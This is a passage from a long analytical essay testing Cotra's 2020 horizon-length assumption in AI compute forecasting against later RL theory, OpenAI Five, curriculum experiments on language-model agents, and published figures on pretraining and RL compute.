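Hilton and colleagues ran the same analysis on three simple video games and a one-on-one version of Dota. In each, the best model for a given compute budget was smaller than in generative modelling tasks such as predicting text or images. For instance, with about 3e18 FLOP, the best Dota model has about 2 million parameters, while the formula the paper uses for language gives about 160 million. A long horizon could explain this, because if each update takes more data, less of the budget is left for a large model. Hilton and colleagues believe this is the reason, but note that the networks also differ in how much computation they do per parameter.

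To be efficient, a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota than on digits with *h* = 1. This supports Cotra's view that some RL problems need far more data than others, but it doesn't separate the effect of horizon from the other things that make Dota harder.

### Why data needs might not rise in proportion

The proposition assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true outside a toy problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of credit assignment in RL for language models, points out that the gradient's variance also depends on how the actions are correlated and on what the algorithm subtracts from the reward. There is no general rule that the variance grows with horizon alone.

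Theory can give a much steeper increase. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) covers a standard result in which the data needed for episodes of exactly *H* steps grows as *H*³, so episodes ten times as long need a thousand times the data. To get the total reward within some amount *ε* of the best possible, an agent can lose only about *ε*/*H* at each step. Detecting such a small difference takes about *H*²/*ε*² samples, and there are *H* steps to learn.

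Much of this increase comes from holding the permitted error fixed while the total reward grows. If the permitted error instead grows in proportion to *H*, as it does when an agent only has to get within 5% of the maximum reward, two of the three powers of *H* cancel and the data requirement is again proportional to *H*. A task ten times longer can therefore need ten times the data or a thousand times, depending on how one defines success.

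### Another meaning of "effective horizon"

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses nearly the same term as Cotra for a different quantity. Its "effective horizon" is roughly how far ahead an agent must search before it can succeed by simply choosing the action that looks best.

They define it using a simple planning method. At each point, the agent tries every possible sequence of *k* actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends, and it repeats this *m* times to get an average reward. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. If there are *A* actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

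$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

where *m*ₖ is the smallest number of random continuations that gives the method at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. An episode of *T* steps then takes about *T*² × *A*^*H* steps of experience to solve. For example, if *A* is 3 and an agent needs to search 2 steps ahead with 81 random continuations, *H* is 2 + 4 = 6. A 50-step episode then takes about 1.8 million steps of experience. Trying every sequence of 50 actions would take about 1e25.

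The effective horizon appears in the exponent, unlike Cotra's horizon, so adding one step triples the data needed if there are three actions. Delaying rewards doesn't necessarily lengthen it. In one of the paper's examples, every good action earns a point, but the agent receives all its points at the end of the episode. The effective horizon stays short because random continuations run to the end and still show which action was better. If only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, the effective horizon is as long as the episode.

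Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They took 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of simple video games) and 33 from small grid worlds, and listed every state each could reach. In about two thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it then played at random for the rest of the episode. This was true of 80 of the 95 environments that PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, solved, but only 24 of the 60 that it didn't.

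The data requirement calculated from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount PPO needed. For DQN, another common algorithm, the correlation was 0.74. Using one algorithm's results to predict the other's gives a similar correlation of 0.77. The absolute predictions were less accurate, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

An agent can also start from a pretrained policy that already plays sensibly. Such a policy may reach rewards that random play almost never finds, and when it does, pretraining shortens the effective horizon. In 82 of the environments, the researchers started PPO from policies pretrained on human play or on similar environments, and the measure accurately predicted how the data requirement changed. However, pretraining doesn't always help, and the measure leaves out generalisation, which means applying what works in one situation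 to similar ones. This is a large omission for language models, which depend on generalisation.

### OpenAI Five's horizon settings

Dota is a less artificial case, since its rewards depend on what players did minutes earlier. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of OpenAI Five's steps, and that the horizon over which the agent counted future rewards rose from 1 minute to 14 minutes during training. Cotra put the game at 20 minutes and the horizon at about 2 minutes.

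The developers tested this setting by taking a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 3 minutes and continuing its training with different horizons. Longer horizons produced a better player, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though with diminishing returns. The experiment shows that the agent could learn from delayed rewards, but the developers did not measure how much data each horizon needed to reach the same skill.

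A later run suggests that the longest setting was unnecessary. The developers trained a new agent from scratch in the final version of the environment, raising the horizon only from 3 minutes to 6. It beat the original more than 98% of the time after using about a fifth of the compute. Most of the reduction in compute probably came from not having to change the game and the network during training, but the result shows that an agent with a 6-minute horizon can play 45-minute games extremely well.

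OpenAI Five could learn from a game before it ended. The system sent experience to the training algorithm every 34 seconds of play and used a learned prediction of future reward in place of the rest of the game. The developers had tried waiting for complete games, but by then the agent had changed so much that the data was often useless or harmful. They also rewarded intermediate results, such as collecting resources, and found these rewards important. OpenAI Five therefore used two of the ways Cotra suggested to avoid long horizons, earlier rewards and a learned estimate of progress, and both worked.

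### Longer tasks for language models

More recent experiments vary the length of training tasks for language models. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 12 billion parameters to carry out tasks on websites, rewarding it only for completing the task and varying how many steps it could take. With a limit of 5 steps, the model learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped early even when it was later allowed more steps. With a limit of 20, it learned much more slowly, and training at first reinforced random clicking because some successful attempts had included it.

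Larger experiments compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 steps with a limit that grew from 10 to 30 during training. The table gives success rates on two sets of web tasks.

| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a 30-step limit from the start gave worse results than no training, but the same limit worked well once the model had learned from shorter attempts. The model might have recovered with more training under the fixed limit, so these results don't show how much extra data it would have needed.

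In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) controlled task length more finely. They chained together up to five school maths problems, each depending on the answer to the one before, and rewarded only the final answer. A small language model solved 3.6% of the five-problem chains before training. Training only on five-problem chains lowered this to 1.5%, while starting with single problems and gradually lengthening the chains raised it to 9.8%.

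Their explanation is that a model learns little from attempts that earn no reward, and success becomes rare very quickly as chains get longer. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes ten steps about once in 1,000 attempts and twenty steps about once in a million. In their simplified theory, the data needed to train directly on long chains grows exponentially with length. If the chains get longer gradually during training, the model has nearly mastered the earlier steps by the time it meets a new one, so the data needed grows only as a power of the length. They assume that the model doesn't forget the earlier steps and that each depth needs separate skills.

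The digit experiment could not show this problem, because its agent got a reward for every correct label, however long the horizon. Because of this problem, proportional growth may be too optimistic for long tasks if the model can't practise on shorter ones.

Training on short tasks only partly substitutes for training on long ones. Motwani and colleagues' model improved a little on chains of six to eight problems, which it had never trained on, but still solved fewer than 4% of them. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model that had learned four-step tasks perfectly from worked examples completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Motwani and colleagues could also use somewhat more short chains and fewer long ones without losing accuracy, but this took more training compute. Lowering Cotra's average by using a smaller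 share of long examples therefore does not always reduce training compute.

A longer training horizon can also worsen performance on simple tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that, for an agent working in a computer's command line, doubling the training horizon reduced success on one simple text-editing task from 5 attempts in 8 to 3 in 8 and nearly doubled the time the agent took. The agent had learned to keep trying, which helped on tasks that required recovering from errors but not on tasks it could already do.

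### When more data doesn't help

Cotra's formula assumes that enough data can overcome a long horizon. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found cases where this did not happen. They trained simulated robots on recordings of up to a billion steps, a thousand times more than is usual in such research. Four standard methods failed completely on the hardest task, moving eight cubes, and often stopped improving on the other tasks well before full success. Larger networks did not solve the problem.

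The researchers traced part of the cause to how some algorithms estimate future reward. These algorithms base the estimate for each step on the estimate for the next, so errors build up. To isolate the effect, the researchers used a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 steps, in which one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. As the lock got longer, an algorithm that used estimates from one step ahead got worse much faster than one that used estimates from 64 steps ahead, even though the task was the same for both.

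Methods that shortened the horizon, by looking further ahead at once or by setting intermediate goals, did much better on the robot tasks, though none mastered all four. Changing the algorithm can therefore matter more than greatly increasing the data. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning only from short segments of a recording can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data. This can happen when an action's consequences fall outside the segment.

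### From toy environments to year-long tasks

Because the digit experiment uses a toy environment where researchers can change one thing at a time, it isolates the noise from misplaced credit, which is only one of the things that lengthen Cotra's horizon. Hilton and colleagues think their result both supports and refines her analysis, since data needs do eventually become proportional to the horizon if everything else stays the same.

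In real tasks, other factors rarely stay the same when length changes, and even length is hard to define. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that took 98 actions over 22 minutes, of which only two changed anything outside the agent: renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Longer tasks are also not necessarily harder. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) points out that working through a long list can take many easy steps, while a hard question may take only one.

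The most important unknown for the forecast is the horizon at which the part of the data requirement that grows with the horizon overtakes the constant part. In the digit experiment, this crossover comes at roughly 100 steps. If it came at 100 seconds for a transformative model, going from Cotra's short-horizon midpoint of 32 seconds to her long-horizon midpoint of a year would still multiply the data by about 240,000, compared with a million under her formula. If it came at one day, the factor would be only about 370. Nobody has measured the crossover for realistic tasks, and the longest horizon in the digit experiment was 256 steps.

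## What next-token pretraining achieved without long episodes

Nobody has measured how the compute needed to train a realistic model rises with its horizon, but language models provide a rougher test. Until about 2024, their developers used almost all of their training compute for text prediction, where feedback is immediate. The models' abilities and failures give some idea of how much a model can learn from short-horizon training.

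### Feedback on every token

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm looks up the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct token} \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The algorithm then calculates how a small change to each parameter would have altered the loss. GPT-3 read up to 2,048 tokens at a time, so one pass over a passage of that length produced 2,048 losses. An RL agent that writes 2,048 tokens and then passes or fails a test gets a single result, which doesn't show which tokens were responsible.

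A change that worsens the model's grammar affects almost every sentence, so its harm shows up within a few tokens. Other skills matter less often. If a change only helps the model remember details from much earlier in a story, and this affects one token in 10,000, the model has to read about 10,000 tokens, nearly an hour of text at human speed, before the change is likely to make any difference. Pretraining therefore has a range of horizons too, although most are very short. Cotra expected language models to get more practice at grammar than at keeping a long story consistent, and so to make more mistakes in consistency than in grammar.

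The reader who argued with Kokotajlo about the definition of horizon length instead counted each full passage as one example. By that count, GPT-3 trained on about 150 million examples, each with a horizon of 11 minutes, which is still within Cotra's short range.

During pretraining, the model reads the next token of human-written text regardless of what it predicted, so its mistakes don't affect what it reads later. By contrast, an agent that deletes the wrong file has to continue its task without that file. Text includes many descriptions of people fixing mistakes, but pretraining gives the model no practice at fixing its own.

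### How prediction could dominate the cost

A large part of the case for short horizons was the view that prediction would teach a model most of what it needs, and so account for nearly all the training compute. For example, Reflection AI's Beam, released in October 2026, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text, according to DemandSphere, which tracks new AI models. That is about 8 trillion subjective seconds, or 250,000 years of reading. If such a model then practised ten million tasks lasting a day each, its total experience would grow by only 11%, and the average horizon would still be about one second.

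For a brain-sized model with a one-day horizon, Cotra's formula requires 6.5e14 day-long data points. Ten million is 65 million times fewer. If the model needed ten billion day-long tasks instead, these would make up 99% of its experience and pretraining only about 1%. So prediction has to reduce the number of long examples enormously, not just teach useful concepts.

### The 2020 job list

The jobs Cotra listed for short-horizon models come in brief, fairly repetitive pieces. Each also needed either records of people doing the work or an environment in which a model could practise it. For customer service, Cotra suggested pretraining a model on internet text, training it further on transcripts of calls, and then having it answer customers with a human ready to step in. RL based on customers' ratings would then improve it. "Short horizon" therefore covered RL with quick feedback as well as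 prediction.

Coding was the most advanced application of language models in 2020. TabNine, a code-completion tool, used a version of GPT-2 trained on about 2 million files. Microsoft had a similar tool, trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. Cotra thought such models were already "a little bit useful" for routine coding. She expected reinforcement learning to improve them, using signals such as whether the code ran and passed its tests.

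Progress on code went well beyond this. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast later, counting design and coordination as well as writing code. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling roughly every month. However, current coding agents are also trained with RL of the kind Cotra described, so this progress isn't all due to pretraining.

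Cotra's list for research assistants included copy-editing, finding papers, formatting citations, summarising and spotting errors in code. Language models now do all of these routinely.

Results in customer service are more mixed. Many companies use language models to answer written questions, but handling speech in noisy settings has proved harder. Cotra's example was Apprente, a startup that McDonald's had bought to automate drive-through orders. McDonald's ended its trial of automated ordering in 2024.

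Cotra's list holds up well overall, though it was too cautious about code. But this is only weak evidence against long horizons, because Cotra made the list while treating long horizons as the default for transformative AI. People could have predicted that language models would write routine code whether or not they believed in long horizons.

The two views differ over the abilities that Cotra thought training on short horizons might not produce, chiefly learning new jobs as quickly as humans do and doing the hardest parts of research. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about almost every topic than any person has read, yet Cotra considered it much less useful than a person in virtually all language-based jobs. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models still had trouble learning from experience, struggling to improve at a complex board game by playing it.

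### Where pretraining alone fell short

Early language models were poor agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4, from 2023, had an 80% chance of completing coding tasks that take a person one minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had the same chance on tasks that take a person fifteen minutes. According to AI Futures Project, when Claude played the video game Pokémon at around that time, it wandered for hours through levels that a person could finish in minutes, got stuck in loops and repeated things it had already done. The group attributes such failures partly to training, which it guesses was about 90% next-token prediction and 9% short coding problems and essays.

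Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks fifteen times as long as GPT-4 could, and the difference doesn't seem to come from more compute. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training took 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.4e25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range of 1.1e25 to 1e26 for the latter. On the central estimates, the newer model used only 1.6 times as much compute. METR's researchers suggested that RL on the outcomes of tasks might explain the faster progress since 2024. Better data and algorithms probably helped too, and this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

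By the end of 2024, researchers were openly debating whether larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* notes that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, pointed to the limited supply of training data. Models had also stopped growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* reports that the best open models have 70 and 123 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3, and score higher overall than the original GPT-4. Smaller models are cheaper and faster to run, so the change didn't necessarily mean that larger ones had stopped improving.

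GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, became the main example in this debate. It was a large pretrained model without the RL that OpenAI was by then using to train models to reason at length before answering. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If each new GPT had continued to use about a hundred times more than the last, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP.

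One explanation is that pretraining had begun to give poor returns. Another, in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, is that GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 got too little RL relative to their pretraining, so they looked weak beside smaller models that had been trained more completely. A version of GPT-4.5 with full reasoning training would have helped decide between these explanations, but OpenAI never released one. xAI's Grok 4 doesn't settle the question either. Transformer reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Opus 4. However, some people suspected that xAI's algorithms were behind its competitors', which could also explain the result.

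When developers of closed models disclose too little, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. If a model performed badly for its compute, this method would underestimate that compute and hide the effect in dispute. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so not all of the gain comes from what they learned in training. Still, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that next-token prediction provides nearly all of a model's capabilities and little else is needed.

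Pretraining itself has kept improving. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest pretraining runs of 2026 took about 1.3e27 FLOP, probably including the one for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It expects runs to reach 2e28 FLOP by 2028, when developers would want 4.5 times as much data as they will have for a model trained with that much compute.

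Algorithms have also improved. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the coding startup matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. The run cost about $500,000 and used roughly half the compute of GPT-3's pretraining. A run ten times larger did better than every open base model available. The comparisons measured how well the models predicted unseen code, research papers and mathematical reasoning, which is what pretraining trains them to do. Magic plans to build coding agents by adding RL and the ability to handle very long inputs.

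### The size of current models

Even the largest of these runs used far less compute than 1e31 FLOP, Cotra's median for short horizons. The first four estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, which considers its Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. The last comes from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*.

| Training run | Estimated FLOP | How many times below 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25 | 480,000 |
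| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4e25 | 160,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5e26 | 67,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 20,000 |
| Largest runs of 2026 | 1.3e27 | 7,700 |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, since the developers of the newer models haven't disclosed their compute.

The leading companies don't publish parameter counts either, but a model's size can be roughly estimated from how many obscure facts it knows. Storing facts takes parameters, and reasoning can't recover an obscure fact that the model never stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by Bojie Li of Pine AI, uses 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Li fitted the relationship between accuracy and size on 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. When he left a model out of the fit and estimated its size, the result was typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The estimates are rougher for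 closed models, and they can be too low if a model refuses to answer questions it could have got right.

Alan D. Thompson quotes an estimate from an earlier version of the paper that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* used the memory of the chips that would run each model to guess 3 trillion for Claude Opus 4, 0.3 to 0.9 trillion for GPT-5 and 10 trillion for Mythos. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was 300 trillion, about 30 times the estimate for GPT-5.5.

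Many current models also use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has a trillion parameters but uses 52 billion for each token. Each active parameter does about 2 FLOP per token, so at three tokens per subjective second the model performs about 3e11 FLOP. That is about 0.3 FLOP for each of its total parameters, whereas Cotra assumed about 30. She mentioned mixture of experts as an exception to the usual ratio, but the design has since become common.

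Cotra's framework implied that the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was roughly consistent with what they could do. A mouse brain has about 1e12 synapses, so a model with 1e13 parameters is only ten times larger by this comparison, yet such models now write software. Useful intellectual work seems to take a smaller model than the comparison with brains suggested. None of this proves that 3e14 parameters was too high an estimate for a transformative model, because nobody has yet built one.

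### Why cheap success doesn't isolate the horizon

If the size estimate was too high, models could do well on modest budgets even if horizons matter as much as Cotra thought. Her formula multiplies the horizon by two quantities that depend on size: the compute per second and the number of data points. With *F* proportional to *P*, the cost is

$$6.5 \times 10^{30} \times H \times \left(\frac{P}{3 \times 10^{14}}\right)^{1.8} \text{ FLOP}$$

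with *H* in subjective seconds. Suppose a model trained with 1.3e27 FLOP does some job as well as a person. It would be tempting to conclude that the job has a very short horizon. But the longest horizon this budget can pay for depends on how large a model the job needs:

| Parameters needed | Cost per second of horizon | Longest horizon for 1.3e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | 6.5e30 FLOP | 0.0002 seconds |
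| 10 trillion | 1.4e28 FLOP | 0.09 seconds |
| 1 trillion | 2.3e26 FLOP | 6 seconds |
| 100 billion | 3.6e24 FLOP | 6 minutes |
| 10 billion | 5.7e22 FLOP | 6 hours |

If the job needs 300 trillion parameters, then under the formula the model should have failed at every horizon Cotra considered, so something other than the horizon must be wrong. If 10 billion parameters are enough, its success is compatible with a horizon of six hours, close to the midpoint of her medium range. Each tenfold reduction in the required parameter count allows a horizon about 63 times longer.

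Knowing the model's parameter count doesn't fully solve the problem. Replacing Cotra's ratio of compute to parameters with Mistral Large 4's raises the longest horizon the compute budget allows for a trillion parameters from 6 seconds to about 10 minutes. Better algorithms also raise this limit. The formula's constants describe the methods of 2020, and if a developer can now get the same result with 50 times less compute, the same budget allows a horizon 50 times longer.

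Cotra thought the lifetime anchor was most likely to be right if a transformative model needed only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and could learn from data points lasting 1 to 10 seconds. She found such a small model quite unlikely, because it would mean that engineers had designed something much more efficient than the brain. Mistral Large 4 already runs within that range of compute. If a model like it turned out to be transformative, its small size alone would enormously reduce the training compute required, so the low total would be weak evidence of whether the horizon was a second or an hour.

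Comparing GPT-4.5 with its smaller competitors suggests that models learned something from practice with feedback on whole tasks that they had not learned from more text prediction. The comparison is crude, because the models' data and algorithms also differed, and it doesn't show how long the tasks had to be. To measure the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to train the same pretrained model on tasks that differ only in length.

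## What reinforcement learning on long tasks has cost since 2024

Since late 2024, developers have trained language models on whole tasks, often with no reward until the end. A single attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In Cotra's units, this is a horizon of hours or days. Under the formula in the 2020 report, training at that horizon takes thousands of times more compute than training at a horizon of seconds. Developers have published enough about this training to show roughly how much compute it has used.

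### How a pretrained model learns from its own attempts

Developers start with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, in this way. Its algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the score of attempt *i* as

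$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where *r* is the reward and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in four succeeds, it scores about +1.7 and each failure scores about −0.6. If all four succeed or all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so the algorithm also reinforces any pointless detours in a successful attempt. This is the kind of misplaced credit that added noise in the digit experiment.

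Agents that use tools learn in much the same way. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the code editor Cursor, describes training Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, to be a coding agent. The agent reads and edits files, runs commands and sometimes makes hundreds of tool calls before it gets its main reward, which depends on the quality of the finished code. When an attempt gets too long for the model's input, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward also applies to the summaries, so the model learns what to include in them.

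*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives unusually complete counts for one such experiment, on tasks in a simulated set of apps called AppWorld. Each of the 90 training steps used 90 tasks, and the agent attempted each task 32 times, for a total of 259,200 episodes. In an average episode, the agent wrote about 11,000 tokens over 42 turns, which is about an hour of subjective time. The agent therefore got about 30 subjective years of practice, using 2,690 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The paper concludes that rewarding outcomes alone can be enough for long interactive tasks. With 8 attempts per task instead of 32, the agent scored 16.4 points lower, but it also got only a quarter of the practice, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of attempts per task from the effect of total practice.

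### RL's share of training compute

The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their RL compute, so the best figures come from open models. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, or 3.75% of what it used for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. If o1 started near R1-Zero's share, o3's RL took more than a third as much compute as its pretraining, but OpenAI has published neither figure. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through post-training.

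*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) breaks down the compute used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million GPU-hours. Turning it into a reasoning model took another 97,000, about 9% as many, nearly all of them for RL. These figures cover only the final training runs. Experiments and failed runs took over 90% of the GPU-hours used for RL. With those included, RL took 17% of the compute for the whole family.

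*Introducing Composer 2.5* gives a much higher figure for Cursor's next model, which is also built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor says 85% of the model's total compute went into the training it added, which would be nearly six times the compute used for the base model. However, the 85% includes further pretraining on code as well as RL, and Cursor doesn't give the split.

Cotra's formula counts arithmetic operations, and RL's share of these is smaller than its share of GPU-hours. During RL, chips spend most of their time generating text one token at a time, which leaves much of their capacity unused. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their maximum speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL.

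The difference is large for Olmo 3. RL used 18.7 billion tokens and pretraining about 6 trillion, so each RL token took nearly 30 times as many GPU-hours as a pretraining token. An RL token should need only about a third more arithmetic, because the model has to generate it before learning from it. RL therefore probably used less than 1% as many FLOP as pretraining. Part of the gap in GPU-hours arose because the chips that updated the model spent about three quarters of the time waiting for new attempts. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese open model, describes the same problem with long agent tasks. The model's developers responded by letting it generate new attempts while training continued on earlier ones.

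Training on long tasks also costs money that isn't counted as training compute. GLM-5's developers built more than 10,000 software engineering environments to train it. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year.

### Returns on more RL

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance improves with RL compute. They found that the share of problems a model solves, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve as the compute *C* increases:

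$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The model's performance starts at *R*₀ and approaches a ceiling *A*. *C*_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, three times *C*_mid gives 75% of the possible gain and nine times gives 90%. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

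The ceiling depends on the method. For example, just calculating the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. So past a certain point, a developer gets more from improving the method than from buying more compute, which Cotra's formula doesn't represent.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), allowing a model to write longer answers made training less efficient at first but raised the performance it could eventually reach, so the longer episodes taught it something that shorter ones didn't. The survey also notes that a larger model overtook a small one using a sixth of the RL compute. In Cotra's formula, a larger model needs more data to train from scratch, but the larger model here had already learned more in pretraining, which seems to have reduced how much practice it needed.

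Researchers agree less about the returns at the frontier. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that RL compute must rise 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Starting from R1-Zero's 3.75%, RL would then use 375 times as much compute as pretraining. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that this estimate is based on little data, and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, takes a middle position. It argues that RL brought fast progress while it used only a fraction of training compute, and predicts that progress will slow once RL is a large part of the budget.

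### The case that the horizon cost has returned

When an episode's only reward comes at the end, its actions can't be judged until then, so the episode's length is a natural estimate of the horizon. At a conversion rate of three tokens per subjective second, most current episodes fall in Cotra's medium range of 17 minutes to 12 days.

| Episode | Tokens | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Average for Olmo 3's reasoning models | 10,000 | 56 minutes |
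| Longest for Olmo 3's reasoning models | 32,768 | 3 hours |
| Round figure for a long agent task | 100,000 | 9 hours |
| Very long agent task | 1 million | 4 days |
| Midpoint of Cotra's long range | 95 million | 1 year |

The 100,000-token episode is very close in length to 8.8 hours, the midpoint of the medium range. Cursor reports that episodes can now span hundreds of thousands of tokens. By Cotra's formula, training a model would take about 33,000 times as much compute if it needed nine-hour data points instead of the same number of one-second ones.

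These times are how long a person would take to read the tokens, and doing the same task might take a person more or less time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Reading that many tokens would take about 90 hours, which is 60 times as long.

Ord makes the case most fully in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compares how many bits of information a model can gain from each kind of training. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 carries up to about 16 bits. But a model that has already learned a lot can guess much of the text, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

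As a rough check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 had about 1e12 parameters, which could store about 3e13 bits, and that it trained on about 1e13 tokens. This also comes to 3 bits per token, which suggests that models retain a good part of the information available to them.

A reinforcement learning episode scored only as success or failure provides at most one bit of information, however long it runs, while reading 100,000 tokens in pretraining provides about 300,000 bits. The episode provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, the result carries about 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% about 0.08, which makes it slow to turn a fairly reliable agent into a very reliable one.

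By this count, the 259,200 AppWorld episodes provided at most 259,200 bits, as many as pretraining would provide in about 86,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. These were still enough to train the agent, so bits about whether a task succeeded are evidently far more useful than the average bit of pretraining text.

Ord himself points out that whether a model succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. He also notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit would provide more than one bit, though perhaps only a few more. His best guess is that RL makes models very good at the particular things they practise but doesn't produce the unexpected new abilities that came from more pretraining. This is a serious worry for a forecast about transformative AI,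 because Cotra's argument was about learning a wide range of jobs. But the worry is about how far skills transfer, which a count of bits can't measure.

### Why the average horizon is still under a second

Cotra's formula uses the average horizon over all the data points in training, and pretraining supplies nearly all of them. Suppose a model pretrains on *N* tokens, each with a horizon of a third of a second, and then practises *M* episodes of *L* tokens each. The average horizon in subjective seconds is

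$$H = \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{N + M \times L}{N + M}$$

This has the same structure as Cotra's example of the simulated creature.

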